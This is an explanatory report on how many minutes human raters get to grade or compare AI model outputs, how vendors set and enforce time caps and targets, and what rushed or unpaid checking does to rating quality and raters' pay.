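# How much time human raters get to judge AI outputs, and how much time checking takes

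## What is a time budget for rating AI outputs, and why is there one?

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to grade or correct what the models write, or to choose between two versions of it. Raters usually work through a vendor, a company that hires or contracts them and sells their work to AI developers. The vendor or its client usually allots a number of minutes to each task, which is the rater's time budget. This budget can be a hard limit, an expectation, a unit of pay or a side effect of a daily quota, and it ranges from about a minute to several hours.

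The size of the budget matters because checking takes time. A rater with five minutes to compare two long answers can probably tell which one reads better, but may not have time to check which one is true.

### One comparison from start to finish

In a comparison, a rater sees two or more outputs for the same request and says which is best. *Project Ohm Handshake Ai Overview* (2026), a set of unofficial notes on a project that began in March 2026, describes this work in unusual detail. The vendor, Handshake AI, recruited specialists in fields such as law, medicine and coding, and paid them $75 an hour.

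The rater claims a task in their own field and reads the request and both answers. They then check whether the citations are real, whether the statistics are accurate, and whether either answer skipped part of the request. Next, they score each answer separately on six dimensions (instruction following, truthfulness, verbosity, writing quality, correctness and overall quality) and justify every score in one or two sentences. Finally, they choose between the two answers and explain the choice in three to seven sentences that cite specific claims or omissions in both.

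A rater writes between 15 and 31 sentences per task, with one or two for each of the twelve scores and the rest for the final justification. Under the project's rules, raters also may not prefer a factually wrong answer to a sound one because it reads better. So the choice is supposed to rest on fact-checking, which is the one step that leaves little trace, because a reviewer can count the sentences but can't easily see whether the rater opened the cited source.

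Other comparisons require far less of raters. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw two answers side by side, marked a preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and could add a note. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Quick preferences like these are inconsistent even when the same person repeats them, and the researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for their later tests.

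### What the choice is for

Many of these choices train a reward model, which is a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe how Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models. Raters wrote a request, picked one of two answers, and marked their pick as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The reward model takes a request and an answer and produces a single number, the score. Training then minimises this quantity for each comparison:

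loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

In this formula, x is the request, y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r is the one the rater rejected, r is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, so training changes the scores little, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training moves the scores towards the rater's order. Meta also subtracted a margin inside the brackets, which was larger for "significantly better" than for closer calls. The finished reward model then scores the chat model's new answers in place of the raters, and further training adjusts the chat model to produce answers with higher scores.

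The formula doesn't account for how the rater reached the decision. A choice made in forty seconds because of good formatting counts as much as the same choice made after forty minutes with the sources open.

Companies also use comparisons to measure their products. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, Kirn Gill II describes his work as a search quality rater at the vendor Telus. He says Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm, and he ranks the results by how well they meet the user's need and by page quality.

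### How the work reaches the rater

There may be several companies between a developer and a rater. AWU-CWA and TechEquity trace one chain from Google to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, and from there to at least seven staffing firms that employ some of the raters. Anthropic also uses data work platforms to find people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas. Handshake AI tells its raters that projects can speed up, pause or end with little notice as a lab's research changes, and some of its projects run on the lab's own platform.

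It is often unclear which of these companies set the time limit. A developer can press for faster ratings without specifying a limit, by having vendors compete. One rater at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled the man in charge of all the Google rating projects telling staff to get their times down because "we don't have this project yet".

Pricing also gives vendors and their clients a reason to limit rating time. Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, pointed out that buyers struggle to structure and price a task when they don't know how long it takes to do well. They proposed varying the time workers get, recording the error rate at each setting, and deriving a fair price from the resulting curve. Commercial practice seems to be simpler. micro1's *project instructions*, a vendor's guide for research teams, describes two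 arrangements: a price per task, typically with a mark-up for possible changes to the instructions, or an hourly rate plus a percentage. Under a price per task, every extra minute of a rater's paid time reduces the vendor's margin. Under an hourly rate, the client pays for the extra time and so has a reason to ask for a limit.

### Four kinds of figure

"Raters get ten minutes" can mean at least four things, and reports often run them together.

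A time cap is a limit after which a task expires or further work on it goes unpaid. Handshake AI defines its "maximum handling time, also referred to as a time cap" as the most time it will pay for. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that Amazon closed on September 30, 2026, the buyer set an "Allotted Time" and the worker saw a running timer. When time ran out, the task was offered to other workers, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. A cap can be much longer than most people take, and it doesn't necessarily depend on how much there is to read. On an earlier Handshake project, described in *Project Watt Handshake Ai Extraction*, raters ranked five answers and then compared four of them with the remaining one. Project Ohm has only two answers to read, but according to the *Project Ohm Handshake Ai Overview*, both projects had the same cap of 1 hour 50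 minutes per task, including revisions.

An average estimated time, or AET, is the time that a vendor or client assigns to a type of task and uses to measure raters, and sometimes to pay them. Despite the word "average", it is a target. Of the 160 US data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 69% had jobs that required them to meet AETs. The estimate can come from software. Appen's *Fair Pay Job Cost FAQ* describes a model, trained on thousands of earlier jobs, that predicts the time per judgment and helps set the price. A customer can replace the prediction with any figure from 10 seconds to 3 hours. Mindrift's *Money talks* (2025) describes a currency of "base units" worth 30 seconds each. The company uses experience and past data to decide how many units to assign to a task, and the pay stays the same if the task takes longer.

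Average handling time, or AHT, is the mean time that a group of raters spends on a task, though vendors also use the term for the mean they expect. It is a standard measure in call centres. Webex's *What is average handling time (AHT)?* gives the example of an agent who spends 225 minutes on 75 chats, for an AHT of 3 minutes. A measured AHT is the figure closest to what raters do, but it depends on whether the total includes tasks such as reading the instructions and revising returned work, which can add a good deal of time.

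A throughput target is a required number of tasks per hour, shift or week. It contains no minutes, so the reader has to work them out:

minutes per task = paid minutes in the shift ÷ tasks required in the shift

The best-known example predates most current rating work. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated Sama, a vendor whose staff in Kenya labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Three workers said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages a day, as BigDATAwire recounts. Sama said the number was 70 per nine-hour shift. Over nine hours, the workers' figures allow about 2.2 to 3.6 minutes per passage, while Sama's allows about 7.7. An unpaid hour for breaks would cut each of these times by a ninth. The workers labelled single passages, so this is weak evidence about comparisons. OpenAI said it had issued no productivity targets, according to the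 Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content*.

In practice the categories overlap. A Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that time beyond the AET went unpaid, which makes that AET a cap. Handshake AI says its caps "reflect the average time needed" for similar tasks. If three tasks take 20, 30 and 70 minutes, their mean is 40, and a 40-minute cap leaves the hardest task 30 minutes short. If the rater stops the clock at the cap, the log shows 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and a vendor that used the average of that log as its next cap would set it at 30 minutes. Vendors may not let this happen, but an average is a poor cap wherever tasks vary much in difficulty. Handshake AI's *Time tracking standards* also list "consistently hitting or exceeding the time cap" among the ways of improperly stretching paid time, so a careful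 rater there has reason to treat the cap as a target to stay under.

### Why the minutes are scarce

Reward models need a lot of comparisons. Touvron and colleagues reported a total of 1,418,091 for Llama 2. The table shows how much labour one million comparisons take, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Minutes per comparison | Hours for one million | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,667 | 8 |
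| 3 | 50,000 | 25 |
| 10 | 166,667 | 83 |
| 30 | 500,000 | 250 |
| 110 (the Project Ohm cap) | 1,833,333 | 917 |

A large company could complete even 250 working years of rating by hiring 250 people for a year, but the cost rises with the time spent on each comparison. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, a million comparisons cost $750,000 in raters' pay at three minutes each and $7.5 million at thirty. At Project Ohm's $75 an hour, they cost $3.75 million and $37.5 million. These figures exclude the vendor's share.

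A developer may also want several opinions on each pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three raters per pair and suggests discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% agree. With three raters and two options, agreement is either 100% or 67%, so this rule discards every pair that isn't unanimous, and the time spent rating those pairs is wasted. The guide prices a human comparison at $2 to $5, which buys 8 to 20 minutes of a rater's time at $15 an hour, or 1.6 to 4 minutes at $75 an hour. A Project Ohm task that ran to its cap would cost $137.50 in pay alone. I assume that nobody collects millions of expert comparisons at that cost, and that the guide's price applies to ordinary raters on short tasks.

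The comparisons also become outdated. Meta collected them in weekly batches because a reward model loses accuracy when the chat model improves and starts to write answers unlike those the raters saw. If raters work slowly and thoroughly, the developer may have replaced the model before they finish a batch.

Since Llama 2, developers have found ways to use fewer human judgments. According to the same guide, an AI judgment costs about a tenth as much as a human comparison. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and language models, guided by those human preferences, label a much larger "silver" set. The researchers train a reward model on the silver labels, test it against the gold ones, and collect more labels for the kinds of example it gets wrong. A later stage uses no further human supervision. Relying on fewer human judgments could leave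 more time for each one, but it also makes a careless one more harmful, because errors in the gold set can spread to the labels based on it.

### Where the figures come from

Most figures for how many minutes raters get on commercial projects come from raters. Their accounts are the best evidence that time limits exist and of how managers enforce them, but weak evidence of how common the limits are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited the 160 respondents to their survey through social media and worker networks, which may well have drawn people with grievances, and both organisations campaign on working conditions. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, with the share of independent contractors given as 23% in one passage and 19% in another. The survey can show that AETs are widespread among its respondents, but not what share of all raters work under them.

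Leaked or reposted instructions, such as the Project Ohm notes, give exact rules for a single project. They can't show how long raters actually took, and a copy may contain mistakes or be out of date. Vendors' help pages are official and often explain the reasons for a rule, but they are usually general. Handshake AI, for example, tells raters only that some tasks take a few minutes and others "significantly longer".

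Research papers describe their procedures more carefully, but their studies are usually small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, uses 821 judgments from 87 participants. Developers' papers cover the large projects but omit many details. Touvron and colleagues report that the first of four entrance tests for Meta's raters took 50 minutes, but their account of the collection procedure gives no time per comparison. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figure for the volume of preference data for Google's Gemini models and only broad statements about how Google prepared its raters. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic on data from "data-labeling services and paid contractors", which confirms that the work takes place but doesn't show how fast it is done.

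Confidentiality agreements explain much of this patchiness. Raters who sign them risk their jobs by describing a task in detail, and most of the raters in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Outsiders therefore tend to learn how many minutes a rater had without seeing the two answers the rater had to judge. That matters because five minutes may be ample for two short replies about a recipe but far too little for two legal memos.

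## How many minutes do raters say they get?

Raters without special expertise who judge chatbot answers have reported getting from one minute to half an hour, and most of the figures are ten minutes or less. Specialists report getting several hours, though they usually spend that time writing test questions and grading criteria. Only one recent figure covers specialists whose main job is to compare answers. People on both generalist and specialist projects say they were given less time while the work stayed the same or got harder.

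### Labelling passages for OpenAI

The oldest of these figures are the quotas at Sama in Kenya, which began work for OpenAI in November 2021. The quotas that workers described work out to 2.2 to 3.6 minutes per passage of toxic text, while Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift works out to 7.7 minutes. Perrigo reports that the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker with 2.2 minutes for a 1,000-word passage would have to read about 460 words a minute, around twice the usual speed, and would have no time left to choose a label. Shorter passages would make up some of that time. With 7.7 minutes, the worker would have to read only 130 words a minute.

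Some passages took thought as well as reading. One worker read a story in which a rape victim later seems to go along with his attacker, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

The size of the project allows a rough check on the two accounts. OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, which around three dozen people labelled. At 250 passages a shift, 36 people would finish 100,000 in about 11 working days. At 70 a shift, they would take about 40. Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, about four months after the work began, so the workers probably didn't keep up the highest rate for long, unless several of them labelled each passage. This doesn't contradict what three workers told Perrigo, because they described the pace demanded of them, which may have been faster than anyone could sustain.

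### Google's chatbot raters in 2023 and 2024

Early in 2023, raters who worked on Google's products began to receive AI tasks, including answers from Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. That April, raters told Thomas Maxwell of Insider that they had between 60 seconds and several minutes for each task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. They said this was too little time to verify the answers and they ended up guessing. One described three hours of research for a 60-second task.

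Ed Stackhouse, a rater at the vendor Appen, gave The Register a similar account in June. He said a rater could get two minutes for an answer that takes 15 to verify, as quoted in Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023). The two estimates of how long a proper check takes, 15 minutes and three hours, are both raters' guesses, probably about very different answers. They show that the raters felt rushed, but they don't measure by how much.

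The best-supported figure from 2023 is three minutes, the shortest deadline for auditing an answer in the documents Bloomberg used for *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023). Six current contract workers also told Alba that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as Google competed with OpenAI.

The raters' guidelines had six points, including specificity, freshness and coherence. If a three-minute task required all six, the rater had less than 30 seconds for each, because reading the answer also took time. One Appen rater compared two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. The instructions included an example about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. But Alba doesn't say which deadlines applied to which tasks, so raters may have had more time for the medical answers.

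All three accounts describe the short end of a range: "60 seconds to several minutes", "just two minutes" and "as short as three minutes". None gives a typical time, and a rater who did mostly five-minute tasks could truthfully have said any of these things about the shortest ones.

Other workers on the same chatbot had quotas but no stated time per task. Accenture employees who wrote sample answers for Bard had to file as many as possible each working day, people familiar with the work told Alba. In June 2024, The Christian Science Monitor cited testimony from a prompt engineer, cosigned by seven others, about contract workers on Gemini completing close to "a thousand tasks a day". It is unclear from the quoted testimony whether that was one person's load or a team's. One person would have had less than half a minute per task, but the time per task can't be worked out from a team's total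 alone.

In February 2023, Google asked its own employees to spend two to four hours testing its chatbot Bard, rewriting answers and giving other feedback, Search Engine Land reported. That was the total for the whole exercise, so it can't be compared with a rater's minutes per answer.

### Five, ten and fifteen minutes in 2025

In September 2025, the Guardian reported the time limits given to two people who rated Google's AI answers. One, at GlobalLogic, had ten minutes per task. The other's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, for answers of about 500 words each. If a task had two such answers, reading the 1,000 words would take four or five of the 15 minutes, leaving about ten to check the facts, choose an answer and write up the choice.

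Three workers at three companies mentioned a figure of five minutes in interviews that AWU-CWA and TechEquity held between April and July 2025, but they meant different things by it.

A former worker at Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs, described projects on which the average task was supposed to take five minutes. Some tasks, however, required the worker to read, grade and comment on a text as long as an essay. Five minutes may have been a reasonable average if most of the texts were short, but it was too little time for one several times longer than the rest.

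A rater at Telus who checked YouTube videos for rule violations described the most extreme mismatch. The estimated time was five minutes, even for a three-hour video. At normal speed, five minutes covers less than 3% of a video that long. Video moderation is only indirect evidence about judging AI outputs, but it shows how badly a time estimate can fit when a company sets it by type of task, regardless of the item's length.

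The third worker did fact-checking on Google projects for Digitive, the GlobalLogic subcontractor. "I do the same thing all day every day," she said. She reported having five minutes per task and said her handling time was closely monitored. At that rate, an eight-hour day contains 96 tasks. Her account is probably the most telling of the three because fact-checking was her whole job and five minutes was the regular allowance, so she wasn't describing one hard item in a batch of easy ones.

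Much longer limits existed at the same time, even on the same platform. The former Outlier worker mentioned some projects with a cap of about one hour and others with two hours for adversarial probing, which means trying to provoke a model into breaking its rules. Both the five-minute and two-hour figures are correct for Outlier, but five minutes was an expected average, while two hours was the point at which the task expired.

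The material also became less familiar for some raters. Google had encouraged them to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Raters who would once have skipped an answer on cardiology, for example, then had to judge some of it within the usual time.

### Specialists who get hours

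The longest time budgets are for a different kind of work, writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an output. AI developers started to buy more rubrics around 2025. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers in this business for *You Could Be Next*, published by The Verge and New York Magazine. Many had worked for Mercor, a vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

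On one Mercor project, a worker wrote a request someone might make of a chatbot, then the ideal response and a detailed checklist defining that response. Each task took several hours. On other projects, the request also had to be a "stumper", meaning one the client's model fails. A retail expert who wrote stumpers about business dashboards started with a target of eight hours per task. Mercor cut the target to five hours and then to three and a half.

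micro1, another vendor, gives the specialists on one of its projects an expected average handling time (AHT) of 12 hours per task for tax experts and one hour for energy engineers. Each has to produce an approved request and two rubrics, one for the model's response and one for its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before answering. The hours include time spent reading instructions and messages and revising old tasks. If a tax expert logged 60 hours and submitted five tasks, the AHT would be 12 hours, even if 15 of those hours went on reading instructions and revising.

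Specialists also write answers for models to learn from. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions such as how best to test thousands of genetic variants for under $50,000. Each question took about two hours.

None of these times is comparable with the time for a single judgment. A rater who compares two answers produces one comparison, but a developer can reuse a rubric for every answer a model gives to the same request. If a developer graded 100 answers with a rubric that took three and a half hours to write, the writing would take about two minutes per answer. The time needed to write a stumper also depends partly on how good the model is, because the writer can't finish until the model fails.

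The one clear figure from 2026 for specialists who mainly grade is the cap of 1 hour 50 minutes on Handshake AI's Project Ohm. That cap is 11 times the GlobalLogic rater's ten minutes, but the project notes don't give an average, so the gap in actual working time could be much smaller.

Dzieza describes another grading project, where a shortage of work put workers under time pressure. A Mercor worker he calls Katya evaluated conversations between chatbots and people who seemed to be practising English. Managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers rushed to complete as many as they could before the supply ran out. Dzieza mentions no target time for these tasks, but raters who worked slowly and carefully got fewer of them.

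### The figures side by side

The table lists the reported budgets in date order, with the undated ones at the end. All times are in minutes per task.

| Source | Client or vendor | Task | Kind of figure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, January 2023, workers' account | OpenAI, through Sama | Label one passage of toxic text | Throughput target | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Perrigo, January 2023, Sama's account | OpenAI, through Sama | Label one passage of toxic text | Throughput target | 7.7 |
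| Insider, April 2023, in Search Engine Land | Google | Judge a Bard answer | Time allowed | 1 to "several" |
| The Register, June 2023, in Fortune | Google, through Appen | Judge the accuracy of a Bard answer | Time allowed, short end | 2 |
| Alba, July 2023 | Google, through outside vendors | Audit an answer | Deadline, short end | 3 |
| The Guardian, September 2025 | Google, through GlobalLogic | Rate AI answers | Time allowed | 10 |
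| The Guardian, September 2025 | Google | Rate answers of about 500 words each | Timer | 30, later 15 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Outlier | Read, grade and comment on a text | Expected average | 5 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Outlier | Unspecified | Time cap | 60 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Outlier | Provoke a model into breaking its rules | Time cap | 120 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Telus | Check a video of up to three hours | Estimated time, also the paid maximum | 5 |
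| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025 | Google, through GlobalLogic and Digitive | Check facts | Handling time | 5 |
| Project Ohm notes, 2026 | Handshake AI | Compare two answers in the rater's own field | Time cap | 110 |
| Dzieza, March 2026 | Mercor | Write requests that a model fails | Target | 480, then 300, then 210 |
| micro1, undated | micro1 | Write a request and two rubrics (tax) | Expected AHT | 720 |
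| micro1, undated | micro1 | Write a request and two rubrics (energy) | Expected AHT | 60 |
| The Information, undated | Unnamed company | Write an expert answer in biology | Approximate time taken | 120 |

### Do the budgets shrink?

The budgets in the table go from minutes in 2023 to hours in 2026. The later workers include tax experts and biologists, and many of the later tasks consist of writing, so the increase doesn't show that raters now get more time for the same work. Within one project, where the task stays roughly the same, the reported changes are decreases. The timer in the Guardian's account fell by half, and the retail expert's target at Mercor fell by 56%.

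A vendor can also increase time pressure by making a task harder without allowing more time. Katya's third project at Mercor was nearly identical to her first, except that she now had to write requests that the model would fail. She had the same amount of time, and the pay was $8 an hour lower. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time requirements shrank and pay fell as projects went on.

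Dzieza's industry sources describe how this pattern could arise. A vendor quotes a developer a price for a batch of data, based on how long each task should take. After studying the first batch, the developer asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task slower, so the quoted price no longer covers the work, and the vendor cuts pay or presses people to work faster. If this is the usual sequence, budgets tend to tighten just as tasks get harder.

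Some of the cuts may be reasonable, because people get faster with practice. A rater who needed 30 minutes for the first comparison may well need 15 for the hundredth, and a vendor that kept the original timer would then be paying for idle time. None of the accounts includes a measurement that could distinguish a reasonable cut from a harmful one.

Practice can't explain every case, though, because some tasks get harder as models improve. A linguist who had written rubrics for a year told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four a week, until the models became so hard to stump that he was lucky to finish one. If he kept the same hours, each rubric took him three or four times as long as before. On such a project, an unchanged time target would give workers a smaller share of the time they need.

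Vendors' records may understate how long tasks take. One Mercor worker, afraid of losing his place, turned off the tracking software when he passed the target time and kept working unpaid, so the log showed him finishing on time.

The pattern of shrinking time limits also partly reflects which raters talk to journalists. A rater whose limit rises from 15 minutes to 30 is unlikely to complain to a reporter about it. The accounts are therefore good evidence that vendors cut time limits sharply on some projects, but not evidence of how often they raise them.

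### What the companies reply

In its fullest answer, given to Alba, Google said that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other attributes instead. This is a fair point about short deadlines, since a rater who only has to decide which answer is more polite has nothing to look up. But the guidelines Alba describes also told raters to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading.

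The company also said that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are not its only way of promoting accuracy. But in the same statement, Google said that it collects ratings on a sliding scale to get more precise feedback "to improve these models", so the ratings evidently affect the models in some way, even if not directly. Google has long drawn a similar distinction for search, where raters' scores don't directly change a page's ranking, but the company could use them to evaluate changes to the system.

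If Google treats chatbot ratings the same way, one rushed rating doesn't change any particular answer, but thousands of them could help decide which version of a model the public gets. Read strictly, the statement could even be true of ratings that train a reward model, because those ratings affect the chatbot only through the reward model. The raters told Alba that they don't know where their feedback goes.

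Google disputed that an automated system flags raters who exceed their time limits, but Alba reports no denial of the three-minute deadline. Google added that its suppliers, as the employers, determine working conditions, including "hours and tasks assigned". Appen didn't respond to Alba, and Accenture said it doesn't comment on client work.

OpenAI denied setting targets at Sama. It had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, so a faster pace would have given it more labels for the same money. That gave OpenAI a motive to want speed, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI asked for it. Sama did reward speed to some extent, since a junior worker who exceeded every target, including those for speed and accuracy, took home up to $1.44 an hour instead of $1.32.

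Mercor told Dzieza that its projects can extend, pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. It attributed many of the complaints to people expecting a full-time job. These answers address the irregular supply of work but don't explain why a target would fall from eight hours to three and a half.

### How far the accounts agree, and who is missing

The accounts are most consistent for Google's chatbots. Between April 2023 and September 2025, workers at several vendors spoke to different reporters and researchers, and nearly all said they had between one and 15 minutes per task. The documents behind Alba's article make it unlikely that the raters invented the short deadlines. The different figures don't contradict each other, since one rater can get a two-minute task and a ten-minute task on the same day.

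Agreement among the raters is weaker evidence that the budgets are too short for the work, because most of the people who gave these figures were unhappy with them and some were campaigning for better conditions. Stackhouse had written to Congress in May 2023 to warn that the required speed could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". In June, Appen dismissed him and five colleagues, citing business conditions. They filed a complaint alleging that the company had fired them for organising, and got their jobs back before the end of the month. He had a reason to pick the worst examples, but he also took some risk by giving them under his own name. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, only somewhat more than half of the workers with estimated times said that these were often too short for accurate work.

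There are far fewer figures to compare for specialists. The Mercor targets come from one retail expert, the micro1 times from one project, and the Project Ohm cap from one set of unofficial notes. Dzieza's other interviews support the claim that Mercor's targets fell, but add no more figures.

The table has no time budgets from raters at several large vendors, including Welocalize, Alignerr, Prolific and Data Annotation Tech, which is Surge AI's platform. Welocalize was among the four biggest employers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. Dzieza describes how Data Annotation Tech dismisses people without telling them, but gives no times for its tasks.

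The developers are just as unevenly covered. Most of the figures for judging chatbot answers concern Google. OpenAI is named only in connection with Sama, where the work was labelling, and no figure clearly belongs to Anthropic or Meta. Some of the specialist projects may well have been theirs, but vendors call the developer only "the client" and forbid workers who find out from telling anyone. Vendors employ raters in many countries, but the only time allowance clearly from outside the United States is the one from Kenya. For example, Alba mentions that colleagues in Manila kept working on Bard after a US team stopped, but not how long they had for each task.

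The table also draws on very few raters compared with the size of the workforce. All three Outlier figures come from one former worker. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates.

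## What happens when a rater runs out of time?

A rater who goes over time usually loses pay, either for the extra minutes or for the whole task. Some vendors also track raters' computer activity. A worker at one of these vendors saw colleagues disappear from a project after they admitted to being slow. Raters respond by rushing, passing hard tasks to others, working unpaid and sometimes asking a chatbot.

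### The task expires

Under the harshest rule, which Mindrift uses, a rater who runs out of time earns nothing for the task. Each task has a time window, and if it closes before the rater submits, the task returns to the pool for someone else. The company explains that its clients have deadlines and that data loses value once a collection period closes. It advises raters to accept a task only when they have time to finish it, and doesn't penalise them for declining.

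That advice helps only if the rater can tell in advance how long a task will take. Two short answers may look quick to compare, but one may depend on a court ruling that is hard to find.

Kayatasks' *What is an expired task?*, a help page from an annotation platform, gives two other reasons for the same rule: clients come to the platform partly for speed, and deadlines stop annotators from hoarding tasks. Someone who claims ten tasks and works on one does hold up the other nine. But preventing this only requires taking tasks back from people who have stopped working on them, so the deadline could be far longer than the task normally takes.

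On Prolific, which connects researchers with people who take part in online studies, a participant can finish the work and still miss out because the timer ran down before they clicked "submit". Researchers typically don't pay for such submissions, though they can choose to, according to Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed-out?*

The former Outlier worker who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity said that raters on a project with a one-hour maximum lost the whole hour's pay if they went over. The two-hour adversarial tasks were riskier because raters had to keep going until the model broke its rules, and they earned nothing if it didn't do so within the two hours. A rater near the end of that time has a strong reason to report a doubtful violation as a clear one.

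Expiry has a similar effect on ordinary comparisons. A rater with two minutes left and one source still to check could run out of time checking it and lose the pay for the entire task. Skipping the check has no consequences for the rater unless a reviewer notices a resulting mistake.

In *digital boss*, Brad Salomons (2026) describes an AI training job in which software timed his tasks and gave them to someone else if he took too long. "I had to rush those tasks," he writes, although he considers himself quick with a computer. His work included reviewing AI outputs, but also matching images and writing prompts. He doesn't name the employer or give the time limits.

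### Pay stops and the work continues

Handshake AI lets raters keep a task after they reach the time cap but doesn't pay for the extra time. Raters still have to complete and submit the task to be paid anything. Handshake AI says hourly pay covers preparing, submitting and revising, so revisions count towards the same cap. If a reviewer returns a task after the rater has used up the cap, the rater has to correct and resubmit it without pay.

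Suppose a project pays $75 an hour for up to 40 minutes per task. A rater earns $50 for a task that takes the full 40 minutes, and the same $50, or about $43 an hour, for one that takes 70. Another 20 minutes of revisions would lower the hourly rate to about $33. The rater could avoid the unpaid work by giving up at 40 minutes, but would then lose the $50. A cautious rater might save ten minutes for revisions, which leaves 30 for the original judgment.

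The company says its caps "help ensure efficiency and fairness across all Fellows", its name for raters. The caps are fair in that every rater has the same maximum for the same type of task, but less fair to a rater who happens to get harder examples. Raters can pause the timer, spread a task over several days and correct the recorded time before they submit.

Handshake AI tells raters to work only while the timer is running and to keep all logged time within the task's cap, so a rater who needs longer can't finish without breaking one of these rules. The company acknowledges on its payment pages that some tasks exceed their caps, so it may not enforce the rules strictly.

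The Telus rater who reported unpaid time beyond the AET thought a timer in RatersHub, the software raters use, enforced the limit. He said "I think", so his account is weaker evidence than Handshake AI's published rule.

A fixed price per task also means that raters who take longer earn less per hour, even without a time cap. Mindrift gives the example of two people on a project advertised at $30 an hour, one who completes ten tasks in an hour and one who completes three. If the price assumes five tasks an hour, each task pays $6, so the faster person earns $60 and the slower one $18. Mindrift calls this normal for task-based pricing and adds that it typically doesn't approve work that doesn't meet its quality standards. Rejecting such work protects accuracy only to the extent that reviewers notice skipped checks.

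### What a cap set at the average does

Handshake AI's caps "reflect the average time needed". The following calculation illustrates how a cap equal to the average could affect raters, using assumed task times rather than measurements from Handshake AI's projects.

Assume that task times follow a lognormal distribution, in which most tasks are fairly short and a few take very long. (The logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve.) A number called σ determines how widely the times vary. If σ is 0.8 and the mean is 40 minutes, the median task takes 29 minutes, and about two-thirds of tasks take between 13 and 65 minutes. The share of tasks that take longer than the mean is:

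share of tasks over the cap = 1 − Φ(σ/2) = 1 − Φ(0.4) ≈ 34%

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. About a third of tasks therefore exceed the cap, and they take 76 minutes on average, of which 36 are unpaid. The share of all working time that falls beyond the cap is:

share of time over the cap = 2Φ(σ/2) − 1 ≈ 31%

A rater who finished every task properly would therefore work almost a third of the time for free, and their effective pay would fall from $75 an hour to about $52. The table shows how the result changes with σ when the mean and the cap both stay at 40 minutes.

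| σ | Median task (minutes) | Tasks over the cap | Working time over the cap | Actual pay at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37 | 42% | 16% | $63 |
| 0.8 | 29 | 34% | 31% | $52 |
| 1.2 | 19 | 27% | 45% | $41 |

When task times vary more, fewer tasks go over the cap, but the overruns are much longer. Raters on the last project in the table lose the most pay, but a vendor that only counted overruns would conclude that this project had the fewest problems.

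The tasks that run over time tend to be the hardest to check, because they contain obscure citations, long calculations or many separate claims. So the rater's effective hourly pay is lowest on the tasks where a careful check is most likely to find an error.

With σ at 0.8, doubling the cap to 80 minutes would cut unpaid time from 31% to 12%, though about 10% of tasks would still go over. The vendor would pay for about 35 minutes per task instead of 28, and dishonest raters could inflate their hours more. The vendor could limit this by reviewing the longest tasks.

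Handshake AI may already leave such a margin, since "reflect the average" could mean that it adds time to the average. If it leaves no margin and recalculates its caps from logs that record no time past the old cap, the next cap in this example would be 28 minutes, and more than half of all tasks would take longer than that.

### Software that records the work

A time limit only works if the vendor knows how long people take. Mercor requires its workers to use a program called Insightful, which records working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and collects what the company calls activity signals. Mercor says this confirms that the person it hired did real work during the hours it pays for. The company looks for long idle periods, unrelated activity and simulated activity. Penalties include reduced pay, removal from a project and, in the most serious cases, suspension from the platform.

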